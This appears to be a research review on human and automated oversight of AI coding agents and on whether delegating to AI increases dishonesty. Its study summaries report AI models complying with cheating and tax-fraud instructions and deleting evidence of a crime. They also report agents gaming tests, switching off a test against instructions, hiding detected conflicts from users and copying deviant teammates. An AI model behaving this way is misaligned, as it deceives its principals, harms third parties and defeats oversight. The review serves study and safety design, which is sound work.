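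Even users who read each approval prompt carefully may miss a harmful action, because a prompt usually shows only the next step. Suppose a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. If the agent copied raw invoices into a file called "report" several steps earlier, its request to send that file will look fine to a user who doesn't know about the copying.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before a task. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through the prompts by reflex. That may well be true, but the figures aren't proof. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users may also reject a safe plan because they want the work done another way.

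Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a nuisance. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed altogether.

### One dangerous command

To test whether people would catch an agent's harmful actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the ordinary one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

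Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The company also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI model decides whether each action may go ahead, and this automated check blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check worked equally well in short and long sessions.

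The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A tester and the check together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), hardly more than the check alone. Testers refused only 5% of the commands that got past the check, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that the software missed seem to have been hard for people to catch too.

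Fatigue may explain why refusals fell from 17% to 5%, but not why 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session. Some probably didn't read it, and others may not have understood it. Fewer prompts would not help someone who can't tell that a command is dangerous.

The fall from 17% to 5% is also less certain than it looks, because each tester saw one dangerous command and the two rates come from different people. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the command's position. If careless testers clicked faster and so reached 50 prompts more often, the refusal rate would fall without anyone getting tired.

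### Reasons for caution about the result

Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default for most of its individual and team customers, so it had an interest in the outcome. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to confirm every few steps won't make them behave safely. But he points out that the check still let 11% of the commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode stops attacks hidden in material the agent reads.

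The setting could have biased the testers' score in either direction. They were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command had wiped the files. Some may have approved the command for that reason and would have been more careful with their own work. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder than they otherwise would.

The study also doesn't report how often the testers or the check stopped harmless commands. A tester or check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic reports that an earlier version of the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions taken from its employees' work. That version also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. This is only about nine misses, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

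The 0.4% and the 89% describe different versions of the check, because the company changed it in between. As a rough guide, though, if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a check with both figures would block about five commands in every 1,000, four of them harmless. That may be tolerable, because the agent usually finds another way to do the work after a block.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, and of those in auto mode, 2.4% did. Users chose their own mode, so people who stayed with manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

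Looking only at flagged sessions can also make one mode seem safer when both are equally safe. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 sessions do serious harm in each mode, and the safety system flags all of them. If it also flags 150 harmless sessions per 1,000 in manual mode and 410 in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions that did serious harm is 10 in 160 (6.3%) for manual and 10 in 420 (2.4%) for auto. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but the published percentages can't rule it out.

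### When a prompt is worth its cost

Even a poor reviewer can be worth having if the harm is large enough. Suppose that 1 command in 1,000 would cause $1,000 of harm, so the average command carries $1 of expected harm. Suppose also that checking a command costs $0.10 of the user's time, which is six seconds at $60 an hour. Then:

net gain per command = share of dangerous commands caught × $1 − $0.10

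| Reviewer | Share caught | Net gain per command |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | $0.90 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | $0.07 |
| Testers on average | 13.6% | $0.04 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | −$0.05 |

With these invented costs, a reviewer has to catch at least 10% of dangerous commands for the check to be worthwhile. The figure for tired reviewers may be too pessimistic, because someone who clicks without reading takes less than six seconds. If the check takes two seconds, it costs about $0.03, and catching 5% of dangerous commands gives a net gain of about $0.02.

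Asking about fewer commands makes a bigger difference. If software could pick out the riskiest tenth of commands, and those commands accounted for nine-tenths of the harm, each prompt would cover $9 of expected harm instead of $1. A reviewer who caught 13.6% would then gain $112 over 1,000 commands, compared with $36 if the agent asked about all of them. She would also see 100 prompts instead of 1,000, which should help her stay alert.

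### What developers say they check

Many developers say they already save their attention for risky requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts. Of those 107, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. But only 47.7% said they generally read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

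These are self-reports, and the testers' results suggest that they may be too favorable. Salerno and colleagues also warn that software that learns from a user's past decisions should not treat every approval as a preference. Someone who has approved 200 installations without reading them, because she was tired of being asked, has not shown that she wants all future installations to go ahead.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review can miss harmful actions because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code.

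Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Knowing about incidents seems unlikely to make people careless, but heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts. Either way, warning people about the risks doesn't look like enough.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, including confirmed losses, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell the user enough to judge the action (some reports involved both). Among cases where the researchers could tell whether the files were recoverable, 40% involved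 a permanent loss.

People rarely post about a deletion they stopped in time, so these reports can't show how often approval works. They do show that "the user approved too much" can mean two different problems. Some users have turned the prompts off, so better wording won't help them. Others can't interpret the commands they are asked to approve, and showing them fewer prompts would help little.

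### Showing the consequences

Hossain and colleagues tested whether more informative prompts help people catch harmful actions. Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful, using one of four kinds of prompt. The third and fourth kinds contained the same facts, but the fourth arranged them around the action's consequences. For example, volunteers given the fourth kind read that an attachment came from raw invoices and that the agent was about to send it to an auditor.

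| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it by consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of about 8 points could range from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening. The fourth prompt also didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 of these harmful requests whether they saw the log or the rearranged version.

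The bigger doubt is whether the prompts would still help in ordinary use, where harmful requests are rare. Suppose a user reviews 1,000 requests, one of them harmful. At the rates in the table, the fourth prompt would raise the chance of catching the harmful request from 45% to 76%, but the user would also refuse about 59 more harmless ones and spend nearly five more hours reading. Real users would start to skim, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk. Prompts like these therefore make most sense for a few actions a day.

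### Deciding in advance

Users could avoid most prompts by setting rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

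One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the user for approval. People in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
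| User decides every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model decides which to ask about | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| User sets rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules protected people least, mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision until the agent asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked. Every attempt to read private information in the simulation was unrequested, so "never" would have stopped them all without blocking anything people wanted done, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Participants could not know this in advance, and "ask" must have looked like the cautious choice. People in all three groups felt about equally in control.

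The difference between setting rules and deciding every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between setting rules and having a model choose did not. The study didn't involve anyone's real money or messages, and its four categories were crude. A rule such as "never spend more than £20 without asking" might have worked better than one that covered all spending.

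The second group's results are evidence against the idea that approval fails because of fatigue. The model sent these users all seven unrequested actions and only three others. They should have refused most of the prompts, but they still approved 46%, compared with 40% among people who saw all 18 actions. In a session this short, cutting the number of prompts did not make people more likely to refuse. Many may have thought that $12 travel insurance was a good idea. The prompts also lacked a notice that the agent was going beyond its instructions, which would be easy to add and test.

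Participants in this study blocked far more than the 13.6% in the coding study. They read plain descriptions instead of commands, and saw at most 18 of them. An unrequested lounge pass is also easier to recognise than a dangerous line of code, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

### Approving a plan instead

The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests another remedy, having people approve one plan at the start instead of fifty commands along the way. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people an agent that did six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. Some could edit the plan before the agent began, some could check and correct each step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

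Taking part did not make people better judges of the agent. Their trust in a plan matched its quality about half the time, whether or not they could edit it. In the three tasks that began with a flawed plan, trust matched quality no more than 27% of the time in any group. The plans were neatly structured and covered most of what the task required. One participant left most of them alone because "they looked fine".

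Letting people edit the agent's plan sometimes made results worse. The plan for setting an alarm was already correct, and the share of correct results fell from about 92% to under 80% when people could change it. Editing helped with a currency exchange in which the plan had wrongly merged two transactions, but it only raised the success rate from zero to about 11%. Checking each step worked better in one task, planning a trip to Japan. The agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request, and letting people correct its steps raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Overall, taking part in planning and in execution increased people's mental load and lowered their confidence.

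The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the case for editing every plan has probably weakened now that agents make fewer bad plans. The experiment also makes the 39% figure less reassuring. The figure suggests that people pay attention to plans, but not that they reject the right ones. Even someone who read the plan perfectly would miss a harmful command that the agent generates later.

### Automated review and undo

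Auto mode replaces most human approvals with an automated check. According to Anthropic, a fast filter first screens each action that isn't on a list of safe ones, and a slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flags. The check receives the user's requests and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to consult the user.

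The check doesn't get tired, which is its clearest advantage over a person. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The user could often say at once whether they had agreed. In an independent stress test with deliberately ambiguous requests, described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the check missed most of the risky actions.

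Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems, even though its own study found that human review caught one dangerous command in seven. Examining one important change is quite different from answering the fiftieth prompt in a test, and the study didn't measure how well an engineer would do it.

Another approach is to let the agent work but keep its changes reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command did, so the agent can undo damage itself. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions.

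An undo button can't recall an email or make a leaked password secret again, so the system still asks before the agent reads sensitive files. The system also leaves the user with a final review, which people can also do badly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected the output, but their checks could not have revealed the hidden defect. They were about equally confident on all the tasks, although they caught far more defects in some than in others.

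Of these remedies, reversible changes seem the best to start with, because they limit the harm even when both the agent and the user make a mistake. For actions that nobody can undo, an automated check seems better than frequent approval prompts, at least for commands that are recognisably dangerous. When the danger depends on what the user meant, it makes sense to ask the user, who is the best judge of that, provided that the agent asks rarely and explains what harm the action could do. No study has yet compared these arrangements directly on real work.

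### An experiment on people's own projects

Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates reviewers who tire as prompts accumulate, and calls for a study measuring this fatigue in real people. A good study would recruit users who agree to see an occasional planted request while they work on their own projects. The software would intercept planted commands so they could never run. An outside group should run the study, since every company that sells agents has a reason to prefer fewer interruptions.

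The researchers would randomly assign people to prompts for every action, prompts only for risky actions, or an automated check, and let half of each group undo changes. They would place the planted harmful commands at random points and keep them rare. They should vary the number of prompts separately from the share that are harmful, because both could affect how closely people read. They should also plant harmless commands that look alarming, to measure false alarms by both people and software. In every session, flagged or not, they should measure the damage and the time users spend on approvals and repairs.

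With one planted command per person, the study would usually need only about 220 people in each group to distinguish a refusal rate of 14% from one of 24%. If people protected their own projects much better than the testers protected someone else's, there would be a good case for keeping the prompts. If they still approved most of the dangerous commands when they saw only a few clearly explained prompts a day, fatigue would not be the main problem, and designers should stop relying on approval for anything that can't be undone.

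## Does delegating to agents make people less honest or cooperative?

People who approve an agent's harmful action may not have seen the harm. But some people want an agent to break a rule for them and would rather not say so. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that AI makes this easier, because a person can set a goal and leave the agent to find a dishonest way of reaching it.

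Their explanation has two parts. The first is that many people pass up a profitable lie because they don't want to see themselves as liars, or don't want others to. A landlord who tells an agent to get the highest rent it can feels and looks less dishonest than one who tells it to fix prices with his competitors, even if the agent does the same thing in both cases. The second is that a human employee shares this reluctance and may refuse a dishonest instruction, while a machine lacks it and may comply unless its developers have given it safeguards.

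### Cheating at dice

Köbis and colleagues tested the first part with the die-roll task, which hundreds of studies have used and which predicts behaviour such as fare dodging. A participant sees the result of a die roll, reports it, and earns the reported number in US cents. In this version everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60.

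In the first study, 597 Americans either reported die rolls themselves or had a simple program report them. Some gave the program a rule for each number, such as reporting a 2 as a 2. Others trained it on one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes. The rest set a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The second study, with 801 people, also let participants choose between delegating and reporting the rolls themselves. Both studies gave very similar results. The table compares the share of honest participants with the share that would have looked honest if everyone had chosen at random.

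| How participants reported | Honest | Honest by random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% | almost 0% |
| By writing explicit rules | 75% | almost 0% |
| By choosing training examples | 50% | 33% |
| By setting a goal | 15% | 14% |

Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so someone who turned it without much thought would usually have been classed as dishonest. The drop to 15% therefore probably overstates how many people meant to cheat. But more than a quarter of participants picked the extreme setting for profit, about twice as many as chance would produce, so they were not simply choosing at random. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the sizes of the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

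Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because a quarter of the participants who wrote explicit rules cheated, compared with 5% of those who reported for themselves. Someone who tells a program to report every 1 as a 6 can't claim to have been misunderstood. The researchers had not expected this result. Perhaps it feels less like lying when a machine makes the report, or perhaps writing one dishonest set of rules is easier than telling ten separate lies.

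In the second study, about half the participants delegated, whichever method they were offered, but the researchers had predicted that more people would delegate when the method was vaguer. People who delegated took advantage of the vagueness, but there is no sign that they chose to delegate because of it.

The wording of a goal seems to affect whether people cheat. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Köbis describes follow-up work, led by Neele Engelmann, in which people were less likely to misuse a setting called "maximize cheating" than one called "maximize profit". Explaining how the system worked did not reduce cheating.

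### Who carries out a dishonest request?

People usually instruct today's agents in ordinary language, as they would a person. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions telling a human agent and a machine how to report die rolls. By their own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, but independent raters put the share at 40%. There was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

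The agents behaved very differently. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 people, who earned a bonus for doing what the principal wanted, and to the language model GPT-4. They later ran a similar experiment in which participants earned money, declared their income, and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports how often agents obeyed fully dishonest instructions:

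| | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Income tax | 26% | 61% |

Human agents obeyed less often than machines, even though refusing cost them money. The gap remained when the researchers swapped the instructions written for people with those written for machines, so differences in how principals wrote to each don't explain it.

This difference in compliance can increase cheating even if principals ask machines to cheat no more often than they ask people. In the die-roll study, 55 of the 390 principals (14%) said they had asked the machine for full cheating. At that rate, about 6 in 100 principals would get a fully dishonest report if human agents carried out 42% of such requests, compared with about 13 in 100 if GPT-4 carried out 93%.

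In the tax experiment, principals wanted machines to cheat slightly more than human agents. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%. In another study, people chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, but were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A company whose agent refuses to cheat may therefore lose customers to one whose agent will.

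Köbis and colleagues also tested three warnings against cheating. Without a warning, Llama 3.3 carried out 79% of the requests for full cheating at dice, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out 98%. The warnings were a general reminder about honesty, a statement that misreporting the roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. The researchers put each one either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating in all six combinations of warning and placement. The other three models mostly continued unless the ban came at the end of the user's request. A user who wants to cheat won't add such a ban, so the company would have to add it automatically and foresee each way of cheating.

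### Do newer models still comply?

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones vary widely. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (January 2026) gave 16 models a much more serious request. Each played an agent monitoring messages at a fictional bank. An employee found evidence of fraud, went to see the chief executive in the basement, and then wrote that he was bleeding and needed help. The chief executive told the agent to delete the employee's messages.

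The agents deleted evidence in 105 of 160 runs (66%). Seven models did so every time, while four never did (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2, and two Claude models). GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten of its runs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the models that always refused, though it had carried out 98% of the requests to cheat at dice. So we can't infer from a model's refusal to hide a violent crime that it will refuse to pad an expense claim, and the reverse inference may also fail.

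The strongest current models do well when someone openly presses them to break a rule. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), they passed at least 93% of tests of whether they would resist unsafe pressure and report misconduct, while models with downloadable weights resisted the pressure in 75% of tests. The exceptions mostly came when a model judged that breaking a rule would do no harm. On three occasions, Claude Opus approved a colleague's decision to switch off a faulty software test, although its instructions forbade changing the tests. It always refused when switching off a check could hurt someone.

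Many agents still cheat when nobody asks them to. *CheatBench* (2026) found cheating rates ranging from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Sol at 71.9%. Telling the agents not to cheat often reduced cheating but did not reliably stop it, and one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated more after a reminder to submit its own work.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested whether agents cheat when they cannot reach a goal honestly. They gave agents 20 programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, the specification for a palindrome checker said to ignore punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The agents had to follow the specification, but a task counted as accepted only if every test passed. Two Claude models never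 cheated, while GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of runs, Qwen in 69% and DeepSeek in 65%.

Some of this cheating may have happened because the instructions didn't say which one mattered more. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying the specification took priority, no model cheated in any of 280 runs. The agents' frequent failure to tell the user about the conflict is harder to excuse, because the three models that cheated recognised it in their reasoning in 95% of runs but clearly reported it in only 27%.

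These agents deceived their principals, whereas GPT-4 lied on its principals' behalf, but the two problems can combine. A manager who tells an agent only to get a product through its safety tests may not care how it does so, and an agent that pursues a high score may fake the results without anyone telling it to. In the programming tasks, the remedy was a clear instruction, but a principal who wants deniability will avoid giving one.

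Agents can also influence each other. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), DeepSeek's agents cheated 78% of the time when a teammate stayed silent, 45% when it was honest and 98% when it was deviant. The effect was much smaller for most other models. Two Claude models never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol always did, without reading its teammate's message.

### Does blame pass to the machine?

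After the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, fares on its rival Lufthansa rose sharply. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system, and the head of Germany's competition authority replied that companies can't hide behind algorithms. Whether a company can avoid responsibility this way depends partly on how other people assign blame.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had about 160 people rate blame from 0 to 100 in a story where an AI made money for its user by hacking bank accounts. Depending on the version, the user told it to hack the accounts, asked only for money, or gave neither instruction.

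| What the user chose | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The goal and the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The goal only | 50 | 74 |
| Neither | 49 | 73 |

Participants blamed a user who asked for money and left the method open about as little as one who hadn't asked for anything. This gives people a reason to keep their instructions vague, though the user in the story had an innocent goal, and participants might have blamed him more if they had suspected him of hoping for a crime. In a further experiment, adding the AI's developer to the story made people see the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause of the harm.

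In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) studied blame in an experiment with real money. At a German university, 149 participants solved logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's pay. The agent was either another participant or an equally accurate program. The person whose pay was at stake could then raise or lower the decision-maker's earnings by up to €4.

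After a failure, people gave an average of €1.30 to someone who had delegated the task to a program and €0.85 to someone who had done it themselves. When the agent was human, the averages were €0.83 and €0.73. Only the first difference was statistically significant, and Feier and colleagues concluded that people can shift blame to a machine but not to a person.

That conclusion is too strong. The two differences are €0.44 and €0.10 before rounding, and the paper does not report a test of whether one is larger than the other. After a success, when there was no blame to shift, people also gave €0.32 more to those who had delegated to the program, although this difference was not significant. They may simply have approved of using the program. Among decision-makers, 56% delegated to the program and 46% to a person, a difference chance could easily explain, so they did not clearly take advantage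 of any leniency.

### How people treat someone who uses AI

Delegation can also affect the people on the other side of a deal. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 3,552 people, 2,905 of whom played five short games in pairs. In each pair, ChatGPT could decide for one of the players, who still received the winnings, so anyone who treated ChatGPT badly was taking money from a person.

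The games included a simple trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they cooperate, but cooperating alone is risky. In the coordination game, both players have to pick the same option without talking. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer.

| | When a person decides | When ChatGPT decides |
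|---|---|---|
| Trusted the other player | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most common option in the coordination game | 69% | 60% |
| Average offer in the ultimatum game | 4.81 | 4.53 |

People were a little less fair, trusting and cooperative when they knew ChatGPT was deciding for the other player. Letting the other player personalise ChatGPT with seven questions about their character made no difference, and neither did previous experience with ChatGPT.

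In other versions of the experiment, participants knew that the other player could delegate but not whether they had. Here behaviour did not get worse. On an index of how much a participant's choices helped both players' earnings, people scored 0.69 when they knew they were dealing with a person, 0.65 with ChatGPT and 0.71 when they did not know. Players who could delegate in secret did so in 41% of decisions, and participants expected this to be common. If they had adjusted their behaviour to those odds, they would have scored about

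0.59 × 0.69 + 0.41 × 0.65 = 0.67

Participants who did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding behaved as if they were dealing with a person. This may be because people need to know that a machine is deciding before they stop thinking about the human who will be paid. The design may also explain the result. Participants in the open versions had to make one choice for a person and another for ChatGPT, which may have prompted them to treat the two differently. Those who did not know made only one choice.

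Disclosure seems to make people less cooperative, which counts against having agents identify themselves. People also delegated slightly less often when they had to disclose it (38% of decisions). But the games were brief, and nobody found out afterwards that they had been dealing with a machine. Someone who learns that a friend's apology came from an agent may be less trusting of the next message, whether or not an agent wrote it.

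### When delegation helped people cooperate

In one experiment, groups seemed to cooperate better when their members delegated. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used a game that resembles the problem of preventing climate change. Six players each start with 40 units of money and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120, they keep what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that they all lose everything.

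If everyone pays 2 each round, the group reaches exactly 120 and each player keeps 20. A player who pays nothing keeps 40 if the other five make up the difference. If they don't, she can expect only 10% of 40, or 4.

In one version, each participant chose one of five simple agents to play for them. Three of the agents each paid a fixed amount. A fourth paid only when the other players had paid little, and the fifth paid only when they had paid enough. In a second version, participants set their own agent's rules. In the third, each group had three people and three agents.

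| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Agents that participants chose | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Agents that participants programmed | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 (69%) |

The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest because there were so few groups. If delegation had no effect, the two all-agent versions combined would still show an advantage at least this large about one time in six by chance. Earnings were more unequal with delegation because some agents paid much more than others.

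Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation helped because it committed people in advance. A player who sees others contributing nothing may stop contributing out of anger or fear, and then the group fails. An agent with fixed rules keeps to the plan. According to Han and colleagues, people who could revise their agent's strategy still aimed for the target, and a bad first round seemed to affect them less than it affected people playing without agents.

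Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe earlier research in which people behaved more fairly when they programmed a machine to act for them, but just as fairly when they only had to decide beforehand what they would do in each situation. The benefit may therefore come from planning ahead rather than from the machine, in which case an agent that improvises from a vague instruction may not provide it.

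Visibility probably matters too, since everyone in the group could see what each agent contributed, whereas no other participant saw the die-roll reports. All the players in the successful versions also had agents, so there was no reason to treat one person's agent as an outsider. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the human players thought people had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed slightly more. This fits the distrust of ChatGPT in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues.

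The games also have different incentives. Misreporting a die roll earns money at no cost to any other player, while a selfish agent in the climate game can ruin its own principal. Delegation therefore seems most likely to encourage dishonesty when the goal is vague, nobody is watching and an outsider bears the loss, and most likely to help when people share a target and commit to visible rules for reaching it.

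Most participants in the climate game said they would rather play for themselves next time. In the die-roll and tax studies that used written instructions, 74% of principals likewise said they would rather do the task themselves next time. Köbis and colleagues suggest always giving people the option not to delegate.

### What might happen in the long run

Cooperation in large groups depends partly on reputation, because people help those who are known to help others. If people ask AI who deserves help, or let agents choose whom to deal with, the AI's judgements could change how often people benefit from cooperating. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) asked 21 language models to judge people in 43,200 short stories. In each story, one person helps or refuses to help another, who has a good or bad reputation.

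Nearly all the models agreed that helping a good person is good and refusing is bad, but they disagreed about how to treat someone with a bad reputation. The researchers simulated a population in which everyone adopted the same rule and people copied the most successful behaviour. The table shows how much people cooperated under four standard rules, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Helping a bad person is | Refusing a bad person is | Cooperation |
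|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | good | good | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | good | bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 0.24 |

Under image scoring, a person who punishes a cheat by refusing to help damages her own reputation. Under shunning, anyone who meets a person with a bad reputation gets one too, whatever they do. Most of the models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer versions tended to be closer to simple standing.

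The best rule depends on whether people agree about reputations. Llama 3.3 70B, which came closest to stern judging, produced the most cooperation when everyone had the same view of each person, but almost none when people kept their own views. Suppose Ann refuses to help Bob because she thinks he is a cheat. Carl thinks Bob is honest, so he considers Ann bad and refuses to help her, and the disagreement spreads. Image scoring produced only moderate cooperation but was less affected by disagreement.

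The simulation assumes that everyone accepts one model's judgements, which makes the effects as large as they could be. The models include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are now old. Perhaps the more lasting finding is that judgements varied with the situation and, to a lesser extent, with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested. Such a bias could exclude the same people from many deals if their potential partners all used the same agent.

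Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model a different risk, that honest agents could make honesty less profitable. In their model, people meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma through agents. A "moral" agent can only cooperate, while an ordinary agent does whatever its user wants. Each person can see which kind of agent the other has.

In Ao and Wu's example, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation at 6 instead of 3. Without moral agents, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they expect at least half of the people they meet to do the same.

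Say that only a third of people are conditional cooperators. Without moral agents, everyone defects and earns 1. A moral agent can break this deadlock, because other conditional cooperators can see that its user is bound to cooperate and will respond in kind. For the first person to adopt one, this turns a value of 1 into 6 when she meets another conditional cooperator, but costs her 1 when she meets a selfish person. If x is the share of conditional cooperators, she gains from adopting it when

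5x > 1 − x

x > 1/6

With x at one third, 60% of conditional cooperators use moral agents. Selfish people then earn 1.8 on average, and conditional cooperators earn 1.16, not counting the extra value they place on cooperation. Nobody earns less than before, but selfish people gain most because they can exploit anyone with a moral agent. If the more profitable type gradually spreads, the share of conditional cooperators falls towards one sixth, and the demand for moral agents disappears. This leaves fewer cooperative people in the population than there would have been without the technology.

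The result depends on people having to deal with whoever they meet. When Ao and Wu let people refuse, one possible outcome is that everyone uses a moral agent and turns away anyone who doesn't. Both types then earn 3, so selfish people have no advantage. Other outcomes still favour selfish people, and the model doesn't predict which will occur. It also assumes that people's values spread according to how much they earn, but this effect may be too slow or too weak to matter while AI is changing so quickly. Commitment helped in the climate game when every player had an agent with fixed rules, whereas in this model it binds only one side, which the other can then exploit.

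### Testing the effects outside the laboratory

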